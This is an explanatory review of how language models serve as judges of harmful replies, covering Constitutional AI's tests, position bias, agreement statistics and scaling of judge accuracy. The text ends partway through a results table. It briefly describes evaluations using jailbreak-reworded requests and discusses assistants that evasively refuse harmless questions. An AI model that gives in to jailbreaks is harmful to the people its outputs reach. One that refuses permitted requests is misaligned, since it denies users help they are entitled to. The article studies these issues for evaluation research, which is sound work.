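# How well language models identify harmful responses: the effects of model size and step-by-step reasoning

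## What does it mean for a language model to identify the less harmful response?

To identify harm, a language model reads a conversation between a person and an AI assistant and decides which of two possible replies is less harmful, or whether a single reply is harmful. A model used this way is a judge, which researchers also call a feedback model, an AI labeller or a grader. Developers use judges to test assistants and to train them, and the use in training has larger consequences.

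Using these judgments for training grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which crowdworkers (people, usually non-experts, paid to label text online) compare pairs of replies and the developer uses their choices to train the assistant. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept the crowdworkers for comparing helpfulness but used a language model to judge harm. An assistant writes two replies to a prompt that invites harm, and the judge picks the less harmful one. The developers then use about 183,000 such choices to train a preference model, which scores replies, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write replies that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It uses no human labels of harm, so if the judge regularly mistakes lectures for harmless answers, the preference model will score lectures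 highly and the assistant will learn to lecture.

It is harder to say how much a judge's accuracy affects the finished product. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google trained two summarising models that differed only in the prompt used to produce their AI labels. The labels matched human preferences 76.1% of the time for one model and 78.0% for the other, and human raters preferred the summaries from the model with the better labels 59% of the time. That is a large effect for a difference of about two percentage points, but it comes from a single pair of models, tested only on summaries. The intermediate preference model trained on the better labels also agreed less often with human choices it had not seen (74.2% against 77.9%). Better labels probably do make a better assistant, but this experiment is too limited to establish by how much.

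Some methods use a judge's verdicts directly as the reward, without a preference model. Lee and colleagues also had a judge grade each reply from 1 to 10 during training, and in *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained each model on its own verdicts about its own replies. If the judge fails to recognize some kind of harm, that error directly enters the reward.

### Comparing two replies, or classifying one

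In the comparison task, the judge sees a conversation with two candidate replies and must choose the less harmful one. Guessing gets half of them right, so the baseline is 50%. Comparisons suit the training of preference models, which requires only a label for which reply is better. They don't show whether the better reply is itself harmful, because the judge must choose one even when both replies are very harmful or both are harmless.

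When Lee and colleagues evaluated their finished models for harmlessness, so many replies were equally safe that ranking them was difficult. They had people rate each reply on its own instead. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices cannot reveal how often raters would have called a tie. A record of 60 choices for A and 40 for B could come from raters who would never have called a tie or from raters who would have called one nine times in ten.

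In the classification task, the judge labels a single reply or a whole conversation as harmful or not. Bai and colleagues built a version of this task from 254 conversations, half harmful and half ethical, in which crowdworkers had tried to bait an assistant. They kept only conversations that both the crowdworker and an independent reviewer had rated at the very top or very bottom of the harm scale, which removed most of the hard cases.

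Classification also needs a rule for what counts as harmful. This rule varies between prompts, and a model's measured accuracy depends partly on how the rule is worded. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) reproduces the prompt for HarmBench, a standard test of how readily models produce harmful output. Under that prompt, a reply counts as harmful even if it includes warnings or its code has errors, but not if it only discusses the harmful act. The prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) refers only to "ethical and safety standards" and instructs the judge to treat refusals and incoherent text as safe.

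### Reading off a verdict

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Bai and colleagues' prompt contains the conversation, a principle such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", the two replies labeled (A) and (B), and then the words "The answer is:". Researchers can read the model's verdict directly from the probabilities it gives to "(A)" and "(B)" at that point.

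Take an invented case. A user asks how to deal with a neighbour's barking dog. Reply A suggests a friendly talk with the neighbour, and reply B suggests playing loud music at the wall at three in the morning. Models report log probabilities, the natural logarithms of probabilities, and suppose the judge gives −0.4 to "(A)" and −1.6 to "(B)". Undoing the logarithms gives 0.67 and 0.20. These add up to only 0.87, because the model left some probability for other continuations, so the last step is to divide each by the sum:

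p(A) = e^(−0.4) / (e^(−0.4) + e^(−1.6)) ≈ 0.77, and p(B) ≈ 0.23.

Only the gap between the two log probabilities matters here. Any pair of numbers 1.2 apart gives the same 0.77.

The developer can train on the values 0.77 and 0.23 directly (a soft label) or round them to 1 and 0 (a hard label). Lee and colleagues read their verdicts the same way, using the tokens "1" and "2". Bai and colleagues added several solved examples before each question (a few-shot prompt; a zero-shot prompt has none). They also drew the principle at random from a list of 16 so that no single wording decided all the labels.

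Chain-of-thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Lee and colleagues first prompt the model to explain which reply is better. A program then adds that explanation and the usual ending to the original prompt, and reads the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. These probabilities now depend on the explanation, which usually states that one reply is better and so pushes them close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues had to move them back toward the middle before training on them.

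A preference model does the comparison without any such question. It reads the conversation with one reply attached and returns a number, then does the same for the other reply, and the higher number wins. Training sets those numbers by way of labelled pairs. For a pair in which the label favours reply w over reply l, Lee and colleagues give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

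loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)),

where r is the score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the polite reply about the dog scores 1.5 and the loud-music reply 0.3, the difference is 1.2 and the probability is again 0.77. The loss is 0.26 if the label agrees with that ordering and 1.46 if it does not, so a wrong label pulls hard on the scores. The scores mean nothing on their own, since adding ten to all of them would change no comparison. A prompted judge also gets its standard of harm in words, which a developer can edit in a minute, whereas a preference model has absorbed its standard from thousands of labels.

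### Position bias

The order of two replies can affect which one a model picks when it reads both in one prompt. To detect this position bias, researchers ask the question twice, swapping the replies the second time. A consistent model picks the same reply both times, even though its position has changed. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries with three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. The largest picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. A model choosing at random would do so in half of all pairs, split evenly between the two positions. When the smallest model repeated a position, it was the second one 99% of the time. The largest model tended to repeat the first.

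The order of the two responses still affects newer models' verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small or cheap models on 1,120 pairs of general answers. When the order of the answers was reversed, the verdict failed to reverse with it in 76.2% of cases for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Zhang and colleagues also detected systematic order effects in language models' verdicts on pairs of summaries. None of these tests used harm comparisons, where the size of the effect may well differ. *DIAL* (2026) cites earlier work in which order sensitivity varied with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

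The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average. Suppose the polite reply about the dog gets a probability of 0.77 when it stands first and 0.60 when it stands second, for an average of about 0.68. Zhang and colleagues explain why the swap helps by using log-odds, the logarithm of one reply's probability divided by the other's. They treat a judge's log-odds as the sum of a preference for the content and a bonus for the position. Swapping the replies flips the sign of the bonus but not the preference. In the example, the log-odds for the polite reply are 1.2 in the first order and about 0.4 in the second. Half their sum, 0.8, is the preference, and half their difference, 0.4, is the position bonus. With only one order, we could not tell how much of the 1.2 came from content and how much from position.

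Many judges return only a letter, without probabilities, so estimating the bonus a reply gets from its position requires pooling many pairs and assuming the bonus is the same size in each. That assumption is doubtful if order matters more in close comparisons. Averaging over the two orders also doesn't add information about which reply is worse. If a judge's choice flips with the order, the averaged label is near 0.5, and a preference model learns almost nothing from that pair about which reply is worse.

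### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

Accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict is right. People nearly always decide which verdict is right, so most papers measure agreement with human labels. Lee and colleagues round each soft verdict to a hard one, score it 1 if it matches the human label and 0 otherwise, and take the mean. The result equals accuracy only if the labels are correct. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a judge that shares the labellers' mistakes scores higher.

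Lopsided data cause a different trouble. Suppose that a person and a judge each classify the same 100 replies:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: harmful** | 12 | 8 |
| **Human: safe** | 8 | 72 |

They agree on 84 of the 100, which sounds good until one notices that a judge with the single answer "safe" would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p(o), with the agreement p(e) that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own rate of "harmful" verdicts:

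kappa = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e)).

Both raters answer "harmful" 20% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The judge's agreement is therefore halfway between chance and perfect. The judge that always answers "safe" gets a kappa of 0.

On a set that is half harmful and half safe, chance agreement drops to 0.5, and the same 84% agreement gives a kappa of 0.68. Chance agreement and kappa therefore both depend on the mix of items. *When Safety Speaks a Language* has several judges vote on each response and checks the majority verdict against human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language. The paper reports average agreement of about 94%, which works out to a kappa of about 0.88 on a balanced set.

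### Judging harm and behaving harmlessly

A high score on any of these measures is weak evidence of how the same model behaves when a user wants something harmful from it. Ding and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, reworded to get past a model's refusals (a jailbreak), and tested how seven models classified them and how they responded to them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B flagged 100% of the requests as harmful when told to classify them, but gave a safe response to 21% when simply told to respond. The models were judging requests here, which may be easier than judging replies. A model can also respond safely without recognising that a request is harmful, as Llama-3.1-8B did in 15% of cases in a further test with four kinds of jailbreak.

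One reason is that an ordinary task doesn't require the model to judge whether the content is harmful. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave six older models 94 hateful passages to translate. When instructed to check the passage for safety first, five of the models produced harmful output less than 5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell by 72 percentage points to 27.7%. Each model acted in line with its own safety judgment in more than 93.5% of cases. The models could recognize the passages as hateful, but mostly did not act on this until they were instructed to check.

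Producing harmful responses and recognizing them also appear to depend on partly different parameters within the model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters that contribute most to harmful replies and least to ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Harmful output under jailbreaks fell sharply, while the models largely kept their ability to detect and explain harm. However, the altered models would be difficult to use as judges because they tended to refuse even when asked only to detect or explain harm. The researchers had to write the opening of the answer for the models to test what they could still do.

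A model can judge which response is less harmful without being a harmless assistant itself. Bai and colleagues took most of their harm labels from a plain pretrained model, and for chain-of-thought they used a model trained only to be helpful.

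## What did the Constitutional AI experiments measure and find?

To justify training an assistant on a language model's judgments, Bai and colleagues first tested how good those judgments were. Their main test used 438 "HHH comparisons", each a conversation with two possible replies, one of which the researchers had already marked as more helpful, honest and harmless. Slightly over half of the comparisons came from a paper published a year earlier.

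### The 221 comparisons from 2021

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the three qualities of a good assistant. They wrote roughly fifty comparisons for each quality and roughly fifty more for an "other" category. By their account, a harmless assistant avoids offensive and discriminatory language, refuses to help with dangerous acts, recognizes disguised requests for such help, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. They noted that what counts as harmful varies with people, cultures and context.

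The researchers chose the right answers themselves. According to MERA's *ruHHH*, a Russian version of part of the test, co-authors approved the labels, aiming for ones that most people would agree with after careful thought. The Russian version has 61 items on honesty, 59 on helpfulness and 58 on harmlessness. If it includes every original item from those three categories, only about a quarter of the original 221 items test harmlessness.

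In 2021 these items weren't really a test of judgment. Askell and colleagues did not ask the model which reply was better. They measured how strongly the user's query raised the probability that the model itself would write each reply:

I(a, q) = log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

Here q is the query, a is the reply, P(a | q) is the probability of the reply after the query, and P(a) is the probability of the same text without it. Subtracting log P(a) adjusts for length, because long texts always have tiny probabilities. Suppose a short, dismissive reply has a log probability of −12 after the query and −14 without it, and a long, careful reply has −80 and −95. The dismissive reply is far more probable, but the query raises its log probability by only 2, compared with 15 for the careful reply, so the careful reply scores higher. The more usual measure, the average probability per token, gave noticeably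 different scores.

A score of this kind measures a model's tendency to write good replies more than its ability to recognize them. Larger models scored higher even without a special prompt. Scores rose further when the researchers placed 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each query. Harmlessness scores rose too, although none of the samples showed the assistant resisting a harmful request.

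Askell and colleagues had not tried to separate good conduct from general ability, so some of the improvement with size may only mean that larger models understand text better. The models did best on honesty, which the researchers found ironic because the same models made things up in conversation. The researchers also noted a weakness in the honesty items, whose labels ignore what the AI knows even though a reply's honesty depends on it.

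A year later, Bai and colleagues found that models could pick the better reply on well over 90% of the 221 items. A model that scores 90% misses only about 22 items, so it is hard to distinguish between strong models by their scores.

### The 217 harder comparisons

Bai and colleagues therefore wrote 217 new comparisons, most of them subtle tests of harmlessness. In some, the response labeled worse is evasive and the one labeled better is both harmless and helpful.

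Two sample outputs in the Constitutional AI paper show this kind of contrast, though they are not test items. The prompt asked for the best career path for a woman. An assistant trained on human labels of harm apologised and said it was unable to respond. The Constitutional AI assistant recommended any career that a woman is passionate about and that uses her skills, regardless of which sex dominates the field, and its examples included engineering, medicine and law.

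Neither reply hurts anyone, so an instruction to choose the less harmful one gives a judge little guidance. The refusal is the worse reply only if refusing a harmless question counts as a fault. A judge that treats every refusal as safe would get items like this wrong without having overlooked any harm. None of the 16 principles used in training covers evasion, although several discourage preachy or condescending replies and a few favor helpfulness. The new items also reflect Bai and colleagues' goal of building an assistant that explains its objections and does not stonewall.

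The main chart combines both sets, which makes its scores hard to interpret as measures of how well models identify harm. At most 275 of the 438 items (63%) concern harm, and that assumes all 217 new items do, along with 58 of the older ones. The combined score also averages the easier old items with the harder new ones. A judge that gets 90% of the old items and 60% of the new ones right scores 75% overall, and so does a judge that gets 80% and 70%, though the second would be the better judge of subtle harm. Bai and colleagues also chart accuracy on the old items alone, but not on the new items alone.

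### Four ways to pick a reply

The chart compares four methods across models of up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The first is a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The second is direct multiple choice, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)". The third adds chain-of-thought reasoning, prompted with "Let's think step-by-step". The fourth samples five chains for each item and averages the resulting probabilities.

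Bai and colleagues published the results as curves, without a table of values. Accuracy improved with model size. Chain-of-thought reasoning helped significantly in the larger models, and averaging five chains helped slightly more. At 52 billion parameters, the judges were still only "becoming competitive" with the preference models.

The small boost from averaging implies that the chains often made the same mistakes on the same items. Because each chain's probability is close to 0 or 1, averaging works much like a majority vote. If three chains give reply A a probability of 0.98 and two give it 0.03, the average is 0.60 and A wins. If each chain had a 75% chance of being right on every item, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right 90% of the time, which would be a large gain. Sampling more chains can correct a chance slip in the reasoning, but not a misunderstanding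 that recurs in most of them.

### Reasoning, or a different model?

The gain from chain-of-thought may not come from reasoning alone. When Bai and colleagues added chain-of-thought to the training pipeline, they also switched from a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, to the helpful-only assistant, because the assistant typically wrote better reasoning. If they made the same switch in the test, the chart compares two models as well as two ways of answering.

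The paper doesn't identify the model that wrote the chains of thought. Its description of the test allows for either a pretrained model or a helpful assistant, and the chart's caption mentions only pretrained models. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of reasoning would require both models' scores with and without reasoning.

The prompts differed too, at least in the training pipeline. The chain-of-thought prompt was formatted as a conversation, and its solved examples included handwritten reasoning. Those examples showed the judge how to reason, but they also contained information about what the researchers considered harmful and why, which could help a judge even if its own reasoning added nothing. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the combined changes improved large judges, but weaker evidence that the reasoning itself helped.

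### Classifying harmful conversations

Two further tests used crowdworkers' attempts to bait an assistant. In the first, the judge had to tell harmful conversations from ethical ones in the set of 254 described earlier, which contained equal numbers of each.

The user's side of these conversations was usually harmful in both halves of the set, so a judge could not succeed by reacting to the topic alone. In an example from elsewhere in the paper, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The assistant's first reply recommends busy hours and small items, and a revised reply advises against theft and suggests food banks. A judge that flags any conversation about stealing would flag both versions and score 50% on a balanced set. Bai and colleagues thought the harmful user messages might have made the task harder for small models and for models with no solved examples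 in the prompt.

In other respects the task was easy, because both raters had placed every conversation at an extreme of the harm scale. This rule made the labels less dependent on any one rater, which mattered because the crowdworkers were rating their own success at baiting the assistant and some people grade more harshly than others. But excluding borderline conversations also raises scores. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of clear cases and 70% of borderline ones. It would score 95% on this test but only 82.5% on traffic that was half borderline.

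Both solved examples and chain-of-thought significantly improved on the zero-shot results. According to the chart's caption, these results were obtained without task-specific training or human feedback. If that means no human feedback of any kind, the reasoning came from a pretrained model itself and not from the helpful assistant, which would make this a cleaner test of chain-of-thought than the main chart. But the phrase could also mean only that the models had received no human feedback on this particular task.

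The second test measured whether models could identify the kind of harm in 287 examples. Bai and colleagues made each example a multiple-choice question with the nine labels that crowdworkers had used most often, so guessing would get 11% right. Classifying harm is a different skill from noticing it. A reply that insults a group and encourages violence against it might reasonably fit two labels, and a model that chose the label the crowdworker hadn't would be marked wrong. Errors can therefore come from overlapping categories as well as from poor recognition.

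### How precise are the scores?

All of these sets are small. If a judge's true accuracy is p and the test has n items, chance in the selection of items gives a 95% margin of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

| Test | Items | Score from guessing | 95% margin at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH comparisons from 2021 | 221 | 50% | ±5.7 points |
| Harder HHH comparisons | 217 | 50% | ±5.8 points |
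| Both sets of comparisons | 438 | 50% | ±4.1 points |
| Harmful or ethical conversation | 254 | 50% | ±5.3 points |
| Type of harm | 287 | 11% | ±5.0 points |

A judge that scores 75% on the combined set could thus have a true accuracy of about 71% to 79% on items of the same kind. The formula treats the items as a random sample from a larger population, but the researchers wrote them by hand, so the uncertainty about other conversations is larger.

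Comparing two judges on the same items can be more precise, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap between them. Suppose one judge is right on 39 items that the other gets wrong, and the other is right on 21 that the first gets wrong. The first judge leads by 18 items, or 4.1 points, with a margin of about 3.4 points, so the lead is probably real. If the counts were 69 and 51, the lead would be the same, but the margin would be 4.9 points and luck could explain the lead. Accuracy curves don't show these counts. A large gain from chain-of-thought would easily exceed either margin, but the small boost from averaging five chains might not.

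A consistent pattern across model sizes is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model answered the same questions. A set of questions that happened to suit one method would favour it at every size.

### The missing crowdworkers

Bai and colleagues concluded that large models "may already be approaching the performance of crowdworkers" in identifying harm, but they report no crowdworker accuracy on the 438 comparisons. The conversation tests cannot measure crowdworkers' accuracy either, because crowdworkers' ratings were the answer key.

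The closest thing to a human benchmark in the main chart is the preference model, which was trained on crowdworkers' choices, but it is a poor substitute. Training on several hundred thousand labels can average out careless mistakes, making the model more accurate than a typical worker. It can also preserve preferences that many workers share. The workers who labelled this training data had probably rewarded evasive replies, which count as wrong on some of the new items.

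MERA reports human accuracy on 178 of the older comparisons, translated into Russian, with five paid annotators per item. Accuracy was 81.5% when the wording of the question varied and 80.9% when it was fixed. The sampling margin on the first figure is nearly 6 points, and even the upper end, about 87%, is below the "well over 90%" that models had reached on the English set by 2022.

That comparison is rough. A program translated the items before people checked and corrected them, the annotators worked in a different language from the models, and the translation has no "other" category. Still, it suggests that paid annotators disagree with the researchers' labels on a substantial share of even the easier items. On those items, the claim that models were approaching crowdworkers may understate how well the models compared. There is no comparable human score for the 217 harder items, which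 matter most for subtle harm.

The 2021 paper gives another reason to doubt that crowdworkers are a demanding standard. Askell and colleagues had US-based workers compare assistants of different sizes in conversation. The assistants' ratings rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally capable, and they attributed the similar ratings to the brief instructions and the workers' incentive to finish quickly. Because the workers were judging helpfulness and honesty, this is only indirect evidence about how well they recognize harm.

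### Beyond 52 billion parameters

According to the main chart's caption, the trends suggest that judges larger than 52 billion parameters will be competitive with preference models trained on human feedback. This was an extrapolation, since Bai and colleagues tested nothing larger. Each model in the series that Askell and colleagues described is about four times the size of the one before, so the next would have had roughly 208 billion parameters. Accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100%. Preference models may also improve with size, in which case the judges would have to improve faster to catch up.

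A follow-up from the same company, Anthropic, used models with up to 175 billion parameters. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) had a pretrained model of that size compare pairs of replies to 97,706 prompts about troubling traits in AI systems, such as a stated desire for power. The model judged each pair by one of nine principles about the good of humanity. The researchers then trained preference models on these judgments and tested them on the same 438 comparisons and on 500 harm comparisons on which four crowdworkers had agreed.

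On the 500 harm comparisons, the largest of these preference models beat one of the same size trained on human labels of helpfulness and harmlessness, even though its own training prompts were not aimed at ordinary harmful content. On the 438 HHH comparisons, Kundu and colleagues claim only that the model preserved performance. An earlier version, trained with principles about five specific traits, did notably worse on these comparisons than the model trained on human labels.

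The result indirectly supports the 2022 forecast, because verdicts from a judge with well over 52 billion parameters were good enough to train a preference model that could compete on harm with those trained on human labels. But requiring all four crowdworkers to agree selects for clear cases, as the extreme ratings did in the 254 conversations. A preference model's accuracy can also differ from that of the judge that labelled its training data.

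The follow-up also gives a reason to distrust smooth extrapolation. Kundu and colleagues trained preference models of five sizes, from 6.4 to 175 billion parameters, on the same verdicts and tested how well they detected nine troubling traits. Average accuracy jumped between 52 and 175 billion parameters instead of climbing steadily with size, and the principles about humanity seemed to work only at the largest size. In the models trained on five specific traits, accuracy on the 500 ordinary harm comparisons fell as larger models got better at detecting the traits. Extrapolating from the models up to 52 billion parameters would have predicted neither change. Kundu and colleagues tested only the trained preference models on the 438 comparisons, and did not report how the 175-billion-parameter judge would have scored.

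## How does accuracy change with model size?

In the 2022 tests, accuracy rose with model size up to 52 billion parameters, but the tests used one company's models and a few hundred items. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues gave the same judging task to four OpenAI models of very different sizes. Mean accuracy rose from 43.8% for the smallest to 93.6% for the largest.

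### OpenAI's graders at four sizes

Each of these judges answered 21 yes/no questions, which the paper calls propositions, about a single reply instead of comparing two replies. The questions include whether the reply contains a short apology, states that the assistant can't comply, criticizes the user's request or values, or contains unsafe content. A formula then combines the answers into a reward for training. If the assistant should refuse a request, an apology and a clear refusal raise the reward, and criticizing the user's request or values lowers it. Mu and colleagues split the task this way because they had seen models do better on narrow questions than on rating a reply against a whole policy.

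The researchers labelled 518 replies themselves and compared the graders' judgments with those labels. They don't give parameter counts, only each model's approximate compute as a share of the largest model's. The largest model is comparable in size to GPT-4.

| Grader | Compute relative to Large | Mean accuracy on 21 propositions | Accuracy on "disallowed content" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSmall | 0.001% | 43.8% | 7.4% |
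| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 92.5% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 92.9% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 96.9% |

Most of the propositions concern manner, so the last column is the closest to a test of recognizing harm.

A coin toss gets half of all yes/no questions right, which makes 43.8% look worse than guessing. But a coin toss is the wrong baseline if nearly all the labels for a proposition are the same. Mu and colleagues don't report how many replies satisfied each proposition, though their scores give a strong hint. A judge that always answers yes and a judge that always answers no have accuracies that add up to exactly 100%, since each is right wherever the other is wrong. On 13 of the 21 propositions, the XSmall and Small scores add up to between 98.8% and 101.2%. The two smallest graders were probably giving one fixed answer to each of these questions, and opposite ones. If so, 43.8% means mainly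 that XSmall's fixed answer was often the rarer one. (OpenAI published the labelled replies in OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024), so anyone can check this inference.)

The scores in the middle of the table are also less impressive if the inference is right, because a judge that always gave the more common answer would average about 74% on those 13 propositions. Medium averages 68% and Large 93%. On disallowed content, always giving the more common answer scores 92.5%. Medium barely beats that, while Large makes less than half as many errors. Large's kappa would be about 0.77 if it answered yes as often as the human labellers did. So most of the real improvement seems to come between Medium and Large, a 200-fold increase in compute with no model tested in between.

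The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers tuned the graders' prompts by hand on these same 518 replies, and their main experiments used the Large grader. If they tuned the prompts with Large, the prompts suit it better than they suit the other graders.

Small graders' probabilities also contained information that their yes-or-no verdicts lost. Mu and colleagues measured how often the finished reward ranked a flawed reply above an ideal one. For requests that the assistant should firmly refuse, this happened in 5.2% of comparisons with the XSmall grader and 0.3% with Large. For requests it should fulfil, the rates were 32.7% and 1.5%. XSmall could support mostly correct rankings because the reward uses the probability of "yes", not the rounded verdict. If a grader gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a harmful reply and 0.8 for a harmless one, both round to yes, but the reward can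 still use the difference to rank them. The test slightly favours Large because the researchers used their own graders to help select its replies.

Assistants trained with graders of different sizes were about equally safe, but those trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests.

### Judges that did worse than guessing

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) found judges that were wrong about harm more often than right. They repeated Bai and colleagues' procedure with two of Meta's LLaMA models as judges, trained preference models on the resulting labels, and checked how often the preference models agreed with human choices.

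| Judge that supplied the labels | Harmlessness, zero-shot | Harmlessness, few-shot | Helpfulness, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 35.6% | 40.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | 45.7% | 57.0% | 66.2% |

The larger judge did better in every column, but it needed solved examples to score above chance on harm. The test used 2,000 human-labelled pairs, so sampling error would be about three points at most, which is too small to explain the low scores. Something biased the labels in the wrong direction. Reversing every choice made by the 7-billion-parameter model's student would have produced 64.4% agreement. The bias was slight, though. These preference models gave the human-preferred reply an average probability of 0.49, so a small bias decided many pairs.

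Yang and colleagues offer several explanations. Some of the 16 principles cover helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and the more helpful reply to someone planning a burglary is usually the more harmful one. Small pretrained models may also respond to the word "harmful" in the question and miss the "less" before it. The human labels may contain errors or biases. Finally, the test included ordinary pairs, whereas Bai and colleagues' conversation test kept only extreme cases. Ordinary pairs are harder, which can lower a score toward 50% but can't alone push it below 50%.

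Yang and colleagues also reran the 7-billion-parameter judge with prompts about harm alone, and the assistant trained on its labels still did badly. GPT-4 preferred the output of Yang and colleagues' own method in 80.3% of comparisons. So the mention of helpfulness in the original prompts can't be the whole problem. But three of the four new prompts asked for the reply that was "less harmful", "less toxic" or "less offensive", so a judge that ignores "less" would have failed again. The fourth asked for the "more ethical" reply, and using it alone would have been a cleaner test.

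The rival method, RLCD, labels replies without a judge. It prompts a model for one harmless reply and one harmful reply, and labels each by the instruction that produced it. Yang and colleagues also had the judges relabel these pairs. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated the assistant trained on the original labels better than the one trained on the judge's labels 86% of the time, but with the 30-billion-parameter model only 55% of the time. The small model could evidently write a harmless and a harmful reply on request better than it could tell them apart.

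### Does the curve flatten?

Since 2025, several developers have released models trained specifically to classify harm, some in more than one size. Most of these developers report F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when both shares are high.

Among these classifiers, accuracy depends little on size. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compares classifiers of replies on six English benchmarks. Qwen3Guard scores 83.57 with either 4 or 8 billion parameters, and HaloGuard scores 83.63 with 0.8 billion. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports 82.7 for its own model on replies and 84.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which is at least 23 times larger. ShieldGemma, the largest model in that comparison at 27 billion parameters, did substantially worse than several smaller ones.

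Training explains much of this. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), one classifier with 0.6 billion parameters scores 84.8 on replies, while another of the same size, Qwen3Guard at its stricter setting, scores 81.3. That 3.5-point difference is larger than the difference between Qwen3Guard's 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions on the HaloGuard benchmarks. Most of these figures come from developers comparing their own product with others, and each paper uses its own mix of benchmarks, so small differences between papers mean little.

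OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) allows a direct comparison of size and training. It describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that reads a written policy, reasons about it and then labels the content. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model got every policy right. This measure is harsh, because a model with 86% accuracy on each of five policies would get only 47% of the items right if its errors were independent.

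| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |

The larger classifier scores 2.7 points higher than the smaller one on the hard test, but no higher on the two public sets. The specialized training added 13.8 points to the larger model's score and 11.5 to the smaller model's. Both models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the difference in computation is less than the sixfold difference in total size. Even gpt-5-thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, did no better on the hard test than the smaller trained classifier.

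Some of this flattening probably comes from the tests. Wrong labels limit the score even a perfect classifier can reach, so strong classifiers bunch together below that limit. A benchmark can also be so easy that strong models all score about the same. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) shows this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. On several public safety datasets, a probe was already near the maximum score after 32 labelled examples. In many public datasets, the words alone were enough to predict the label.

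Wu and Wei therefore built pairs of examples that share nearly all their words. In one, a request asks which home printer can make passable twenty-pound notes, and its harmless twin asks about stage money. They measured the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one, and defined the error E as the distance from a perfect score of 1. The law they fitted is easiest to see on their test of true and false statements, where models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family followed

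E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

with N in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the model cuts the error by about 14%. Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters therefore gains about 2 points, and going from 32 to 64 billion gains only 1, so a plot of the score appears to level off even though the error keeps falling at the same rate. The same form of law held on all six tasks, including harmful requests and policy violations, with a different slope for each. Slopes also varied between model families. On true and false statements, a doubling cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 and by only 7% in Ministral-3.

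Wu and Wei's result is good evidence that larger models contain more usable information about harm, at least up to 72 billion parameters. It doesn't establish that a model will use that information when prompted for a verdict, because the result comes from probes trained on up to a million labels. Their harm examples were also requests rather than responses.

### When a stronger model agrees less with people

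Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found that the newest general model they tried matched human labels worst.

The check covered four judges and 200 replies. Two of the researchers had labelled each reply safe or unsafe without seeing any judge's verdict.

| Judge | Errors in 200 replies | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14 | 93.0% |
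| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 91.0% |
| Llama-Guard-2-8B | 31 | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 | 82.0% |

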